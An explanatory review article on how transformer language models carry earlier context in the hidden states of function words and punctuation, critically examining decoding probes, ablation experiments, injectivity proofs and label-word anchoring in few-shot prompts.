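# Function words and punctuation as carriers of accumulated context in language models

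## How one position in a text can hold what came before it

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and calculates how probable each possible continuation is. Nearly all current models use a transformer, a kind of neural network that keeps a list of numbers for each word and punctuation mark in the text. Several research groups have examined these numbers at places where one would expect them to contain little information, such as a comma, a full stop or the word "the". Some of them report that they could recover much of the preceding text from the numbers at such a place, more than from those at a noun, and that models depend on these numbers. These are separate claims, and one can be true without the others. Understanding why requires knowing how a transformer moves information from one word to another.

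### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Language models process text as tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. Many tokens are whole words, and others are fragments such as "ing". *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) also lists punctuation signs and the empty space between words as tokens. A comma therefore has its own position in the sequence and goes through the same computation as a noun.

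The model first looks up a vector for each token, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers set during training. Every comma starts from the same vector, whatever the text around it (some models add a second vector for the position in the sequence). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how the vectors then pass through a stack of layers in decoder-only models, the design behind the GPT family. The smallest GPT-2 has twelve layers, and larger models have several dozen. The vector at one position after one layer is called the hidden state of that position at that layer.

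Each layer changes the hidden states in two steps. The first is attention. An attention head computes, for a given position, one weight for that position itself and one for each earlier position. The weights add up to 1. The head then takes a mixture of the hidden states at those positions, in proportion to the weights, and adds it to the state at the position in question. A layer has many heads working side by side. In the second step, a feed-forward network transforms the state at each position on its own, with no input from any other. In symbols, leaving out a rescaling step:

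$$\tilde{x}_i^{\,l} = x_i^{\,l-1} + \sum_{h}\sum_{j\le i} a_{i,j}^{\,l,h}\,x_j^{\,l-1}\,W^{\,l,h}, \qquad x_i^{\,l} = \tilde{x}_i^{\,l} + \mathrm{FFN}^{\,l}(\tilde{x}_i^{\,l})$$

Here $x_i^{\,l}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$, and $a_{i,j}^{\,l,h}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to position $j$ when it updates position $i$. The learned matrix $W^{\,l,h}$ determines which part of the state at $j$ the head copies, and in what form. Because $j \le i$, information moves only forwards through the text, so the state at the third token depends only on the first three tokens.

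Both steps add to the old state instead of replacing it. A hidden state is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added to it since. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that the residual stream is the only channel between components in different layers and at different positions. If a name in the first line of a text affects a word in the tenth, hidden states carried the information about that name. After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

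### Six tokens through a two-layer model

The text "In Peru, the capital is" splits into six tokens: "In", "Peru", the comma, "the", "capital" and "is". A good model will give "Lima" a high probability as the seventh token. A very small hypothetical model with two layers and one attention head in each could use a single number in every vector to represent whether Peru has been mentioned. At the start, this number is 1 at "Peru" and 0 everywhere else.

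In layer 1, the head updates the comma with weights of 0.1 on "In", 0.7 on "Peru" and 0.2 on the comma itself. If the head copies the Peru number unchanged, the comma's Peru number becomes 0.7. The token is still a comma, but its hidden state now contains information about the second word. To keep the calculation short, we can assume that the Peru number stays the same at every other position and that the feed-forward steps don't change it.

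In layer 2, the head updates "is", the position where the model has to predict "Lima". It puts a weight of 0.6 on the comma, 0.2 on "Peru" and 0.2 on the rest. The Peru number at "is" becomes 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.62, of which 0.42 came through the comma and 0.20 directly from "Peru".

Information about earlier words has to be added to the comma's vector at least one layer before a later word can read it there. In layer 1, the comma still has the same starting vector as every other comma, so a head that attends to it from "is" gets no information about Peru. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes the general pattern, in which a head in the first layer writes its output into the residual stream and a head in the second layer reads it.

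The article in fourth place could have carried the information from "Peru" instead of the comma, since it also comes after "Peru". In a model with three layers, it could even have taken that information from the comma and passed it on. The preposition in first place could not have carried this information, because no text precedes it. Real models have many heads and layers, so a fact from early in the text may end up in several states at once, and a later position may have several routes to it. This redundancy causes much of the difficulty in this field.

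### A word's meaning and the state at its position

The comma in the example adds almost nothing to what the sentence says about Peru, but the model's hidden state at the comma can still contain a good deal of information about Peru. Statements such as "commas carry context" describe this hidden state, and they sound paradoxical only if read as describing the comma itself.

Zhang, Lin and Li (2025) give an example from Google's Gemma2-9B-it in *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens*. They used two prompts, "Answer the question in Chinese: What is the capital of Russia?" and the same text with "UK" in place of "Russia". They had already identified components of the hidden state that correspond to "Speak Chinese", "Russia" and "UK". Each component first became active at the word that names it, and then again at later colons, articles and newlines.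 The newline after the country name is the same token with the same starting vector in both prompts, but its state differs with the country. The colon's state cannot differ between the prompts because the colon comes before the country.

An experimenter can erase a comma's hidden state but leave the comma in the text, so the sentence stays grammatical. Deleting the comma also removes its hidden state, but it changes the sentence.

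### Function tokens, content tokens and stopwords

Linguists divide words into function words, which mark grammatical relations, and content words, which name things, actions and qualities. Tokens can be divided the same way. A function token is a punctuation mark or a grammatical word such as an article, preposition or conjunction. A content token comes from a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. Stopwords are a more makeshift category, made up of common words that a researcher has put on a fixed list and decided to treat as dispensable. These lists differ in whether they include punctuation or negations.

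Researchers group these tokens in different ways. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, use short lists of three articles, ten prepositions and six punctuation marks. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) sorts words by part of speech, separating determiners and prepositions from nouns, verbs and adjectives, and treats punctuation as its own class. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, treat stopwords, punctuation and articles as three categories, although "the" is both a stopword and an article.

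Zhang and colleagues select tokens by frequency alone. They ranked the tokens in a one-billion-token sample of a web corpus and took the most frequent until the set covered 40 percent of all occurrences, which gave 122 tokens. Most are the function words and punctuation marks a grammarian would expect, but the list also contains single digits, the dollar sign, an opening curly bracket and the string "201", which begins every year of the 2010s.

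Several of the doubtful cases matter for the experiments:

- "Not" is a grammatical word, and frequent enough for the 122. Take it out of "The drug is not safe" and the sentence says the opposite. The same list has the fragment "'t", which holds the negation in "don't" and "can't".
- A newline looks like blank space, but in a prompt it often marks where a question ends or a new example begins. Dangal and Shakya used it as a neutral filler to replace function tokens, and concede that it is not neutral, since newlines have a structural role of their own in some models' vocabularies.
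- A colon in running prose is ordinary punctuation. When a prompt ends in "Answer:", the colon may be the last token before the reply, and the model then has to compute the first word of the reply from the state at that colon. Whatever the reply depends on has to be there by the final layer, and it would have to be there if the last token were a noun.

A result about "function tokens" may therefore owe something to a few members of the class that carry meaning or mark structure.

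### Four claims and the experiments that test them

**The prefix can be decoded.** The prefix is all the text before a given token. To decode it, researchers train a second network, often called a probe, to rebuild the prefix from the hidden states at that token alone. If the probe succeeds on texts it did not see in training, the states contain information about the prefix. Ferrando and colleagues warn that any probe may have learned to do the task itself, with little help from the states, and that a probe's accuracy is not evidence that the model uses the information the probe recovers.

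A probe can decode earlier text from a position even when the model does not gather context there in particular. Suppose a probe recovers "In Peru" from the state at the comma nine times out of ten, and does equally well with the state at "capital". The prefix is then decodable at the comma, but no more so than at "capital". Attention moves some context into nearly every position, because the model has to predict the next token at each one.

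The claim that a model gathers more context at one position than at others has two parts: information moves into that position, and more of it moves there than elsewhere. Decoding scores for different kinds of token can help test the comparison if information is equally easy for the probe to extract from all of them. To test the movement, an experimenter can block attention from a position to earlier ones, so that its state takes nothing from them, and then do the same at other positions. *Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) did this for the answer words in few-shot prompts, which contain a few solved examples. It set the attention weights from those words to all preceding words to zero in chosen layers and checked whether the model's output changed. A change shows that the blocked information mattered, but the absence of one is harder to interpret because the information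 may normally arrive and go unused.

Later positions might well not use the context a token has gathered. For example, the comma could gather more about Peru than any other token does, but the model might need this only to predict the next token, "the". If the heads at "is" attend directly to "Peru", no later position would depend on what the comma holds.

**Later positions read it from there.** A high attention weight is the weakest evidence for reading. Wang and colleagues treat gathering and reading as separate hypotheses. To test reading, they compared the attention weights from the final position to each answer word with the model's answer, which gives a correlation. Models also give large weights to some positions regardless of content (attention sinks), so weight alone does not show that useful information was passed on.

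Ablation is an intervention that disables part of the computation, or of the input, to see what depends on it. In representation-level ablation, the experimenter leaves the text whole and either erases chosen hidden states or prevents later positions from attending to them. These two methods can give different results. In the Peru example, setting the comma's state to zero while keeping the attention weights fixed lowers the Peru number at "is" from 0.62 to 0.20. Barring "is" from attending to the comma redistributes the head's weight among the other positions, so "Peru" gets 0.5 instead of 0.2 and the number falls only to 0.50. The comma holds the same information in both cases, but an experimenter who used the second method might conclude that it hardly matters. Ferrando and colleagues also caution that zeros and random noise can put a model into conditions that never occur in normal use,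 so the damage may result from later layers receiving unusual input.

An interchange intervention replaces a hidden state with one from another run instead of with zeros. The experimenter runs the model on "In Kenya, the capital is" and copies the hidden state at the comma into the same position in the run on "In Peru, the capital is". If the model now outputs "Nairobi", later positions get the country from the comma. If it still outputs "Lima", they get the country, or at least enough information about it, from elsewhere.

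In an ablation experiment, a set of positions is necessary if performance falls when the experimenter erases their states, and sufficient if performance survives when only their states remain. Neither property implies the other. If the comma and the article each hold a full copy of "Peru" and the model can use either one at "is", each position is sufficient but neither is necessary. If the comma holds the country and the state at "capital" holds the kind of answer wanted, each may be necessary, but neither is sufficient.

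Later positions can read information from a comma even if deleting the comma doesn't change the model's answer. When the comma is deleted from "In Peru, the capital is", the model recomputes every later state from the new text. The position of "the" may then hold the context that the comma held before, and the model still answers "Lima".

Token-level ablation removes tokens from the text before the model reads it. The experiment is easy to run and its effect is easy to measure, but a drop in performance doesn't prove that the deleted tokens stored context, because deletion does several things at once. Removing the comma from "In 2019, 40 firms closed" puts two numbers side by side, and a model might misread them even if the state at that comma had never held anything about the prefix. Text without articles is also unlike most of the model's training data, and deleting a token moves all later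 tokens up by at least one place.

Razzhigaev and colleagues ran a decoding experiment and a deletion experiment, and they interpret the effect of deletion as consistent with the view that models store context in minor tokens. Neither experiment intervenes on a hidden state, so it remains an assumption that the model gathers context at these tokens and later reads it from them. Deleting an equal number of content tokens as a control would show whether minor tokens matter more than content tokens, but not why. Showing that deletion does harm because stored context is lost would require keeping the same tokens in the text, erasing only their hidden states, and finding that the model fails on the same questions.

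## Reconstructing the preceding text from a single token's hidden states

Razzhigaev and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the text preceding a token from that token's hidden states, and compared its errors across all the tokens in random fragments of Wikipedia articles. The network made the fewest errors at determiners (words such as "the" and "this") and punctuation marks, while nouns were among the tokens where it made the most. They take this as a sign that models may use seemingly unimportant words to collect memory or overall meaning.

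Researchers try to turn vectors back into text partly because of privacy. Companies often store a vector in place of a sentence, for example to search a collection of documents, and want to know whether someone who obtained the vector could read the sentence. Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, recovered between 50 and 70 percent of the input words from popular sentence vectors. It is more surprising to recover a sentence from the hidden state at a comma, because that state, unlike a sentence vector, is not designed to summarise the sentence.

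### The decoder and its score

The method has four steps:

1. Razzhigaev and colleagues run a text through the model they want to examine and record the hidden state of each token after every layer.
2. A linear layer, whose weights they train, pools the vectors of one token into a single vector.
3. A two-layer perceptron, which is a small neural network with a nonlinear step in it, transforms the pooled vector.
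4. A copy of the examined model takes the result as its input and tries to generate the prefix. They train this copy too, so its weights no longer match the original's.

In symbols, with $f$ for the pooling and $g$ for the perceptron:

$$e_i = g\big(f([h_i^1, h_i^2, \ldots, h_i^L])\big), \qquad C_i = -\log P(w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1} \mid e_i)$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$, and $w_1$ to $w_{i-1}$ are the tokens before it. The contextualization score $C_i$ is a loss, so a low score means that the decoder gave the true prefix a high probability. The decoder has to produce the tokens before token $i$, but not token $i$ itself. In "In Peru, the capital is", it has to produce "In Peru" from the states at the comma, and "In Peru, the" from the states at "capital".

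Only the pooling step is linear, so the method should not be called a linear reconstruction of the prefix. The two are easy to confuse because the same paper also measures how linear the model's own layers are. The distinction affects how to interpret a low score. A purely linear probe can do little more than extract what is already explicit in the vector, whereas this decoder is an entire language model and can fill gaps in the prefix with plausible English. The warning by Ferrando and colleagues that a probe may do much of the task itself is therefore especially relevant here.

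Razzhigaev and colleagues trained their decoder on random fragments from TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories, and from five other public collections of textbook-like passages, lessons and code. They tested it on Wikipedia and noted which word each token came from, to sort the scores by part of speech. They examined models of different sizes from the OPT, Phi and Llama families. In all of them, determiners and punctuation had the lowest average scores, where lower is better, and singular and plural nouns had some of the highest. Prepositions also had low scores, and adjectives had high ones. One limitation they list is that the method's accuracy may depend on the decoder's architecture, training data and optimisation.

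### From a loss to an amount of information

A low loss at commas alone doesn't show how much the decoder got from the comma's hidden states. Suppose the decoder's average loss is 2.0 nats per prefix token at a comma and 3.0 nats at a noun. A nat is about 1.44 bits. Raising $e$ to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is the number of equally likely options that would leave the decoder just as uncertain. The perplexity is $e^{2.0} \approx 7.4$ at the comma and $e^{3.0} \approx 20.1$ at the noun.

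Both numbers look impressive beside a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. But English is predictable, and a decoder that received no hidden state at all would also do far better than chance. If its loss is 3.2 nats, the picture changes:

| What the decoder receives | Loss per prefix token (nats) | Perplexity | Saved by the state (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| States at the comma | 2.0 | 7.4 | 1.2 |
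| States at the noun | 3.0 | 20.1 | 0.2 |
| No state | 3.2 | 24.5 | 0 |

The comma's states now reduce the decoder's loss six times as much as the noun's, which barely reduce it. With a no-state loss of 6.0 nats, the reductions would be 4.0 and 3.0 nats, which would suggest that both tokens hold a great deal of the prefix and that the comma holds a third more. The decoder's losses are the same in both cases, 2.0 nats at the comma and 3.0 at the noun.

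The no-state decoder does so well because the probability of a prefix is a product of probabilities for single tokens:

$$C_i = -\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} \log P(w_j \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{j-1}, e_i)$$

The probability of each token $w_j$ depends on the vector $e_i$ and the true tokens before $w_j$. Once the decoder has "In Peru, the capital", it can predict "is" with almost no information from $e_i$.

The comma and the noun also have different prefixes, each with its own no-state loss. If the commas in the sample tended to follow stock phrases such as "for example" or "on the other hand", the no-state loss at commas might be only 2.3 nats. The comma's states would then have reduced the loss by 0.3 nats, hardly more than the noun's 0.2, and the two scores would differ mostly because the text before the commas was easier to predict.

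Razzhigaev and colleagues report no baseline for how well a decoder reproduces the prefix without hidden states. Their ranking therefore shows where the decoder reproduces the prefix best, but not how much of the prefix the states supplied. A proper baseline would require training a second decoder without any state. Feeding zeros to the finished decoder would probably give too high a loss, because zeros would be unlike its training inputs.

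An experiment with a different aim shows how much the baseline can matter. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) searched for a single input vector that would make a language model with fixed weights reproduce a given text. They define the vector's information gain as the model's loss on the text without the vector minus its loss with the vector. The texts were old books from Project Gutenberg, fan fiction that appeared online after October 2024 (too late for the models to have seen it in training), and lists of random English words.

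With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector was enough to reproduce 1,568 tokens from the books or the fan fiction, but only 792 tokens of random words. The vector supplied roughly the same amount of information each time. The average information gain was 4,866 bits for books, 4,769 for fan fiction and 4,541 for random words, and these differences are small given the spread between texts. The model reproduced longer passages of prose because it could predict more of the prose without the vector. A raw reconstruction loss such as the contextualization score combines the information in the vector with the model's own ability to predict the text.

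### Other reasons why commas might score better than nouns

Commas and nouns differ in more than what their hidden states contain; for example, their prefixes differ in length. Razzhigaev and colleagues' printed formula for $C_i$ uses the probability of the whole prefix, so the losses on the individual tokens add up. However, their text refers to cross-entropy loss and perplexity, which researchers normally average over tokens. The paper does not make clear whether they used summed or averaged losses for the ranking.

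If the loss is summed over the preceding tokens, a comma after 40 tokens with a loss of 2.0 nats per token scores 80, and a noun after 10 tokens with a loss of 3.0 nats per token scores 30. The noun would count as carrying more context because its score is lower, even though the decoder does worse per token when reconstructing text from it.

An average avoids this problem but still depends on length. The first words of a fragment are hard to predict because nothing comes before them, and later words are easier, so a longer prefix can have a lower average loss even if the state contributes nothing. But when the prefix is long, a single vector has to cover more tokens, so it reduces the loss per token by less. Which effect is stronger depends on the decoder and on the length of the fragments. Punctuation could benefit from a longer prefix, because full stops come at the end of sentences, whereas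 a noun may well be the second word of a fragment. Determiners could not benefit in the same way, since many sentences begin with one.

The comparison is also slightly biased within phrases. In "the old harbour", the prefix at "harbour" contains the prefix at "the" and also the words "the old". If the score is a sum over tokens, the noun's score includes two more tokens and is slightly worse even when both states are equally informative. A fairer test would compare neighbouring tokens such as these, scoring the decoder only on the part of the prefix they share. This would remove most of the differences in length and text difficulty. Razzhigaev and colleagues report no comparison at matched prefixes or lengths.

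A token's identity also gives the decoder clues about what came before it. If the token is "photosynthesis", the prefix probably had something to do with plants. A comma gives almost no such clue, and "the" gives little more. Based on token identity alone, nouns should have lower losses than commas, but Razzhigaev and colleagues found the opposite. This supports their interpretation, because controlling for token identity would probably widen the gap. A simple control would be to train the same decoder on the token's starting vector alone, before any layer has added context to it.

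Word frequency is harder to rule out as an explanation. The 122 frequent tokens that Zhang and colleagues selected make up 40 percent of their sample of web text. If a decoder trains on random positions from similar text, about two fifths of those positions will be at these tokens. It trains on the comma in thousands of contexts and can learn which part of the comma's states varies with the prefix. It may train on "harbour" only a handful of times, so it has to rely on what it has learned from other nouns. A lower loss at commas might then mean only that the decoder has had more training at commas. One could check this by drawing the same number of training positions from every part of speech, or by comparing common nouns with rare ones.

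The difference between the training and test text could make this worse. The decoder learned from simple stories, lessons and code. Wikipedia articles contain many names and technical nouns that are rare in that material, while commas and words like "a" and "the" are much the same in both.

Determiners and punctuation had the lowest losses in every model that Razzhigaev and colleagues examined, across three families and several sizes, so the ranking is unlikely to be specific to one model or training run. But the text was of the same kind for all of these models, with frequent commas and rare individual nouns. Token frequency could therefore confound the ranking, and repeating the experiment with more models of the same kind would not remove that confound.

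Comparisons between models are less reliable than comparisons within one model. The decoder is a copy of the examined model, so a larger model also gets a stronger decoder, and a lower score may reflect the decoder more than the hidden states. Kuratov and colleagues add that such losses depend on the vocabulary, and advise against comparing their absolute values between models with different vocabularies.

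### Which layers the text comes from

Because the decoder receives the states from all layers at once, a low score does not show which layers contain the prefix. Suppose a comma holds the name of a country only after layers 10 to 15 of 32, and an article holds it only after layer 30. The pooled vector can contain the name in both cases, so both tokens may get the same score. The layer matters for whether later words use the name, because a name that first appears in the article's state after layer 30 can reach later positions only through the last two layers. Locating the prefix would require training a separate decoder for each layer and comparing their losses.

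Wan, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Information Leakage from Embedding in Large Language Models*, did compare layers, but they wanted to know whether a company could recover a user's text from hidden states. They imagined a service in which the user's computer runs the first layers of a model and sends the hidden states to the company, which runs the rest.

One method, a similarity search, finds for each position the vocabulary entry whose starting vector is closest in direction to the hidden state. In Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, its F1 score, which measures the overlap between recovered and original words on a scale up to 100, fell from 85 at the earliest layer to 65 at layer 10, 54 at layer 20 and 17 at the last layer. Another method passes the hidden state straight to the model's output layer, which normally calculates the probabilities of the next token. Its F1 score rose with depth,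 from 0.2 to 23, probably because training shapes the late states to predict the next word, which in running text is also one of the input words.

Whether the same states seem to lose or gain the text therefore depends on the recovery method. Wan and colleagues then trained a third decoder, based on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, to turn the states after layer 30 back into the starting vectors. Word overlap, measured by ROUGE-1, rose from 26 with the similarity search to 66 with this decoder. Much of the text was still present after layer 30, but in a form that the similarity search could not recover.

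However, Wan and colleagues gave each method the hidden states at all positions, so a decoder can recover the word "Peru" from the state at "Peru" without any context from the comma. The fall in the similarity search's performance shows that a token's state moves away from its starting vector as it passes through the layers, but not that context from earlier tokens takes that vector's place. Razzhigaev and colleagues cite the study among those finding that a model's representations contain information about the entire previous context, but the study does not test how much of that context a single state holds.

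### The correlation with linearity

Razzhigaev and colleagues also compare the contextualization score with a property of the layers. They take the hidden states of all tokens after one layer and after the next, centre and normalise both sets, and look for the single matrix $A$ that best turns the earlier set into the later one:

$$A^* = \arg\min_{A} \big\lVert \hat{H}^{l} A - \hat{H}^{l+1} \big\rVert_F^2, \qquad E_i^l = \big\lVert A^* h_i^l - h_i^{l+1} \big\rVert_2$$

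$\hat{H}^l$ contains one row for every token, and the double bars denote the size of the remaining differences. $E_i^l$ is the error that remains for token $i$. The larger it is, the more the layer's change to that token's state differs from the linear change that the common matrix applies to all tokens.

Razzhigaev and colleagues average this error over the layers and correlate it with the contextualization score across tokens. A low error means high linearity, and a low contextualization score means more context, as they confirm on the demo page for their software. A positive correlation between the two therefore means that tokens from which the decoder recovers more of the prefix tend to change more linearly from layer to layer, which matches their written description of the result.

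All 13 coefficients they give are positive. The square of a coefficient is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for:

| Model | Correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b | 0.561 | 31.5% |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.515 | 26.5% |
| OPT-6.7b | 0.482 | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-mini 128k instruct | 0.410 | 16.8% |
| OPT-1.3b | 0.406 | 16.5% |
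| OPT-2.7b | 0.401 | 16.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.367 | 13.5% |
| OPT-13b | 0.359 | 12.9% |
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 0.328 | 10.8% |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.239 | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.199 | 4.0% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 0.152 | 2.3% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.050 | 0.25% |

Razzhigaev and colleagues call this a strong correlation. That is generous even for Gemma-2-9b, where linearity accounts for less than a third of the variation, and it doesn't fit Llama-3 8B at all. They note that every coefficient is statistically significant, with a p-value below 0.05, but with enough tokens even a very weak correlation meets that threshold. A correlation of 0.05 needs only about 1,540 independent tokens. The gap between the two versions of Llama-3 8B is also odd. They have the same architecture and differ only in the Instruct version's additional training, yet the coefficient is 0.050 for one and 0.328 for the other.

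Frequency could produce some of the correlation without any direct link between context and linearity. The matrix $A^*$ is fitted to all tokens at once, so frequent tokens have more weight in the fit and their errors tend to be small. If the decoder is also better trained on frequent tokens, their contextualization scores will be low as well. Computing the correlation separately for commas and for nouns would show whether any of it remains.

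A token that takes in a lot of context would also not necessarily look linear. The matrix is applied only to the token's own earlier state, so new information that attention brings in from other positions ends up in the error. A comma that kept collecting context in every layer should therefore have a large error. A small error would fit better with a comma that takes in the context in a few layers and then carries it along with little change, but an error averaged over all layers is not enough to rule out other possibilities.

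### Every state determines its prefix in principle

Even when a noun's score is high, its hidden states almost certainly contain no less of the prefix than other tokens' states, in the strict sense of "contain". *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that, for practically all settings of a transformer's weights, two different texts never lead to exactly the same hidden state at their last token, which is what "injective" means here.

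The proof takes two different texts and treats the squared distance between their final states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, because the transformer's components are. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random choice of weights has no chance of hitting. So if one setting of the weights gives the two texts different final states, almost all settings do. If the texts differ in their last token, switching off everything except the starting vectors gives such a setting. If they differ only earlier, one can set an attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first token where they differ, which also makes the final states differ.

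Training starts from random weights, so the untrained model gives different texts different hidden states with probability one. Nikolaou and colleagues show that a step of gradient descent cannot compress a region of possible weights with positive volume into a set with zero volume. With probability one, the trained model therefore still gives different hidden states to all texts up to its maximum length after any finite number of steps. Someone could still deliberately make two texts produce the same hidden state, for example by giving two vocabulary entries the same starting vector.

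The theorem is stated for the last token of a text, but it applies at every position because information moves only forwards. The state at a comma in the middle of a text is the same as if the text ended there. The state at each comma, article and noun therefore determines its entire prefix. A perfect decoder with unlimited precision would have zero loss at all of them, so there would be no ranking of tokens by loss.

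Real models calculate with a limited number of digits, so collisions are possible in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of every pair among 100,000 texts, about five billion pairs, and found no two the same. They then added every possible next token to each of the ten texts whose states were closest together and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision. However, some states were close. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between the states of two texts was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 in the middle of the model and 0.620 after the last layer. A difference of 0.001 satisfies the theorem, but a trained decoder may well fail to detect it.

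The theorem guarantees that an answer exists but doesn't show how to find it. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes the same point about a related problem, which has a single correct answer that is hard to compute efficiently.

 That study, like the recovery experiments of Nikolaou and colleagues, works with the hidden states at all positions of a text.

A text is easy to recover when the hidden states at all its positions are available. The algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues starts at the first position, tries vocabulary entries until one produces the observed state, and then moves to the second position with the first token known. In GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 texts of 20 tokens each without error, averaging 28 seconds per text. For a text of ten tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000 entries, it has to check at most 320,000 candidates. With only the state at the last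 token, one cannot confirm the first token before guessing the other nine, and a brute-force search would have to cover about $10^{45}$ combinations. Nikolaou and colleagues consider exact recovery from the final state alone possible in principle, but leave an efficient algorithm to future work.

### How much text one vector can hold

Limited precision also limits how much text a single state can determine. Kuratov and colleagues calculate that a vector of 2,048 numbers with 16 bits each has 32,768 bits, enough for about 1,931 arbitrary tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256. Beyond this length, there are more possible token sequences than vectors, so some sequences must share a vector. Ordinary texts are a tiny fraction of these sequences, so they need not share vectors even when they are longer.

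Models can use a fair part of this capacity. Sastre and Rosá (2025), in *Memory Tokens*, added a new token to a model's vocabulary and adjusted only its starting vector until the model reproduced a given text from it. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced all the texts they tried, including 20 passages, averaging 213 tokens, from a blog post. Of those passages, Llama 3.2 3B reproduced seven, Llama 3.2 1B one, and GPT-2 none. Kuratov and colleagues reached 1,568 tokens with Llama 3.1 8B, but they counted a text as reproduced once 99 percent of its tokens were correct.

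In terms of capacity, the hidden state at a comma in the middle of a paragraph could thus hold the whole paragraph. But that state comes from a single pass through a model trained to predict the next token, whereas Sastre and Rosá adjusted a vector for each text over up to 3,000 rounds, with the text itself as the target. They mention an intermediate case, 500xCompressor, in which a trained network produces the compressed representation. With texts of similar length and a single compressed token, its word overlap with the original was only around 0.6 out of 1, while Sastre and Rosá's optimised vectors gave exact copies.

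Given these results, the contextualization score most plausibly measures how easily the prefix can be recovered from a token's hidden states. The prefix is present at both the comma and the noun, but the decoder of Razzhigaev and colleagues recovers it from the comma's states with fewer errors. This can still matter, because the model's own later layers also have to extract information from these states. An attention head does this by a simpler method, copying from a state through one learned matrix, while the decoder is a complete language model trained for this one task. Some of what the decoder recovers may be of no use to any attention head, and a head may use only one fact, such as a country's name, which hardly affects the loss on a long prefix. Repeating the ranking with a series of decoders, from a single matrix to a full language model, would show whether function tokens have an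 advantage when information is extracted by methods the model itself can use.

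## Label words as collection points in few-shot prompts

To test whether a model gathers information at one position and reads it there later, researchers have to examine the model's own attention, and few-shot prompts are convenient for this. One such prompt is: "Review: A tender, funny film. Sentiment: Positive Review: Two hours I will never get back. Sentiment: Negative Review: The cast is wonderful. Sentiment:". The two solved examples are called demonstrations, and the model has to continue after the last colon. Researchers call it in-context learning when a model does a task from demonstrations in the prompt, with no change to its weights.

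Wang and colleagues proposed that the label words "Positive" and "Negative" are anchors, meaning tokens whose hidden states collect information that later positions use. In the shallow layers, near the input, the state at "Positive" accumulates information from the first review and the state at "Negative" accumulates information from the second. In the deep layers, which they define as starting around the midpoint of the model, the final colon attends to the label words to get the information for the answer.

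"Positive" is an adjective, so the hypothesis is about a content word rather than a function token. It belongs here because it requires the token's state to hold information about the preceding review, as other researchers claim for commas and articles. "Positive" has the same starting vector whatever review comes before it, so the final position can't use that vector alone to link texts like the first review with this label. However, a model can often classify a film review correctly just by knowing what "positive" means, which makes several experiments harder to interpret.

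### Three averages of information flow

Wang and colleagues first estimated how much each attention link matters for the answer, using a saliency score:

$$I_l(i,j) = \Big| \sum_{h} a_{i,j}^{\,l,h}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_{i,j}^{\,l,h}} \Big|$$

As before, $a_{i,j}^{\,l,h}$ is the weight that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to position $j$ when it updates position $i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss on the task. The derivative is the rate at which the loss changes with a weight. Multiplying it by the weight estimates how much the loss would change if the weight fell to zero. With one head, a weight of 0.3 and a derivative of −2 give a score of 0.6. A large weight that doesn't affect the loss gets a score near zero, so the score is more informative than the weight alone.

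From these scores, they calculated three averages for each layer:

- $S_{wp}$, text to label: the links into each label word from all the tokens before it.
- $S_{pq}$, label to target: the links from the label words to the final position.
- $S_{ww}$: all other links.

The experiments used GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, on four classification tasks: film review sentiment (SST-2), question types (TREC), news topics (AGNews) and emotions in dialogues (EmoC). Each prompt had one demonstration per class. The text-to-label score was high in the shallow layers and declined with depth. The label-to-target score was low in the shallow layers but became the largest of the three in deeper ones. Both were usually above the average of the other links. Prompts with two demonstrations per class gave similar curves.

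These averages cover very different numbers of links. The SST-2 demonstrations total about 18 tokens and the new review about 19. If the label words are the 9th and 18th of 37 tokens, $S_{wp}$ is an average over 25 links, $S_{pq}$ over 2 and $S_{ww}$ over 639. Many of the 639 connect words within a review and probably have little to do with the answer, so their average is easy to exceed. A stricter test would compare the links to the final position from label words with those from other tokens, such as the earlier colons.

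### Cutting the label words off from the text

To test the gathering step, Wang and colleagues cut the label words off from all earlier positions, in either the first five layers or the last five. As a control, they did the same to random non-label words. They also ran the test on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. They measured how often the model still chose the same label (label loyalty) and how much its five most probable next words overlapped with the original five (word loyalty).

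Isolating the label words in the first five layers changed the output most. Isolating them in the last five, or isolating random words, hardly changed it. Isolating the label words in more of the deep layers still had a negligible effect. Information that matters for the answer therefore reaches the label words in the early layers.

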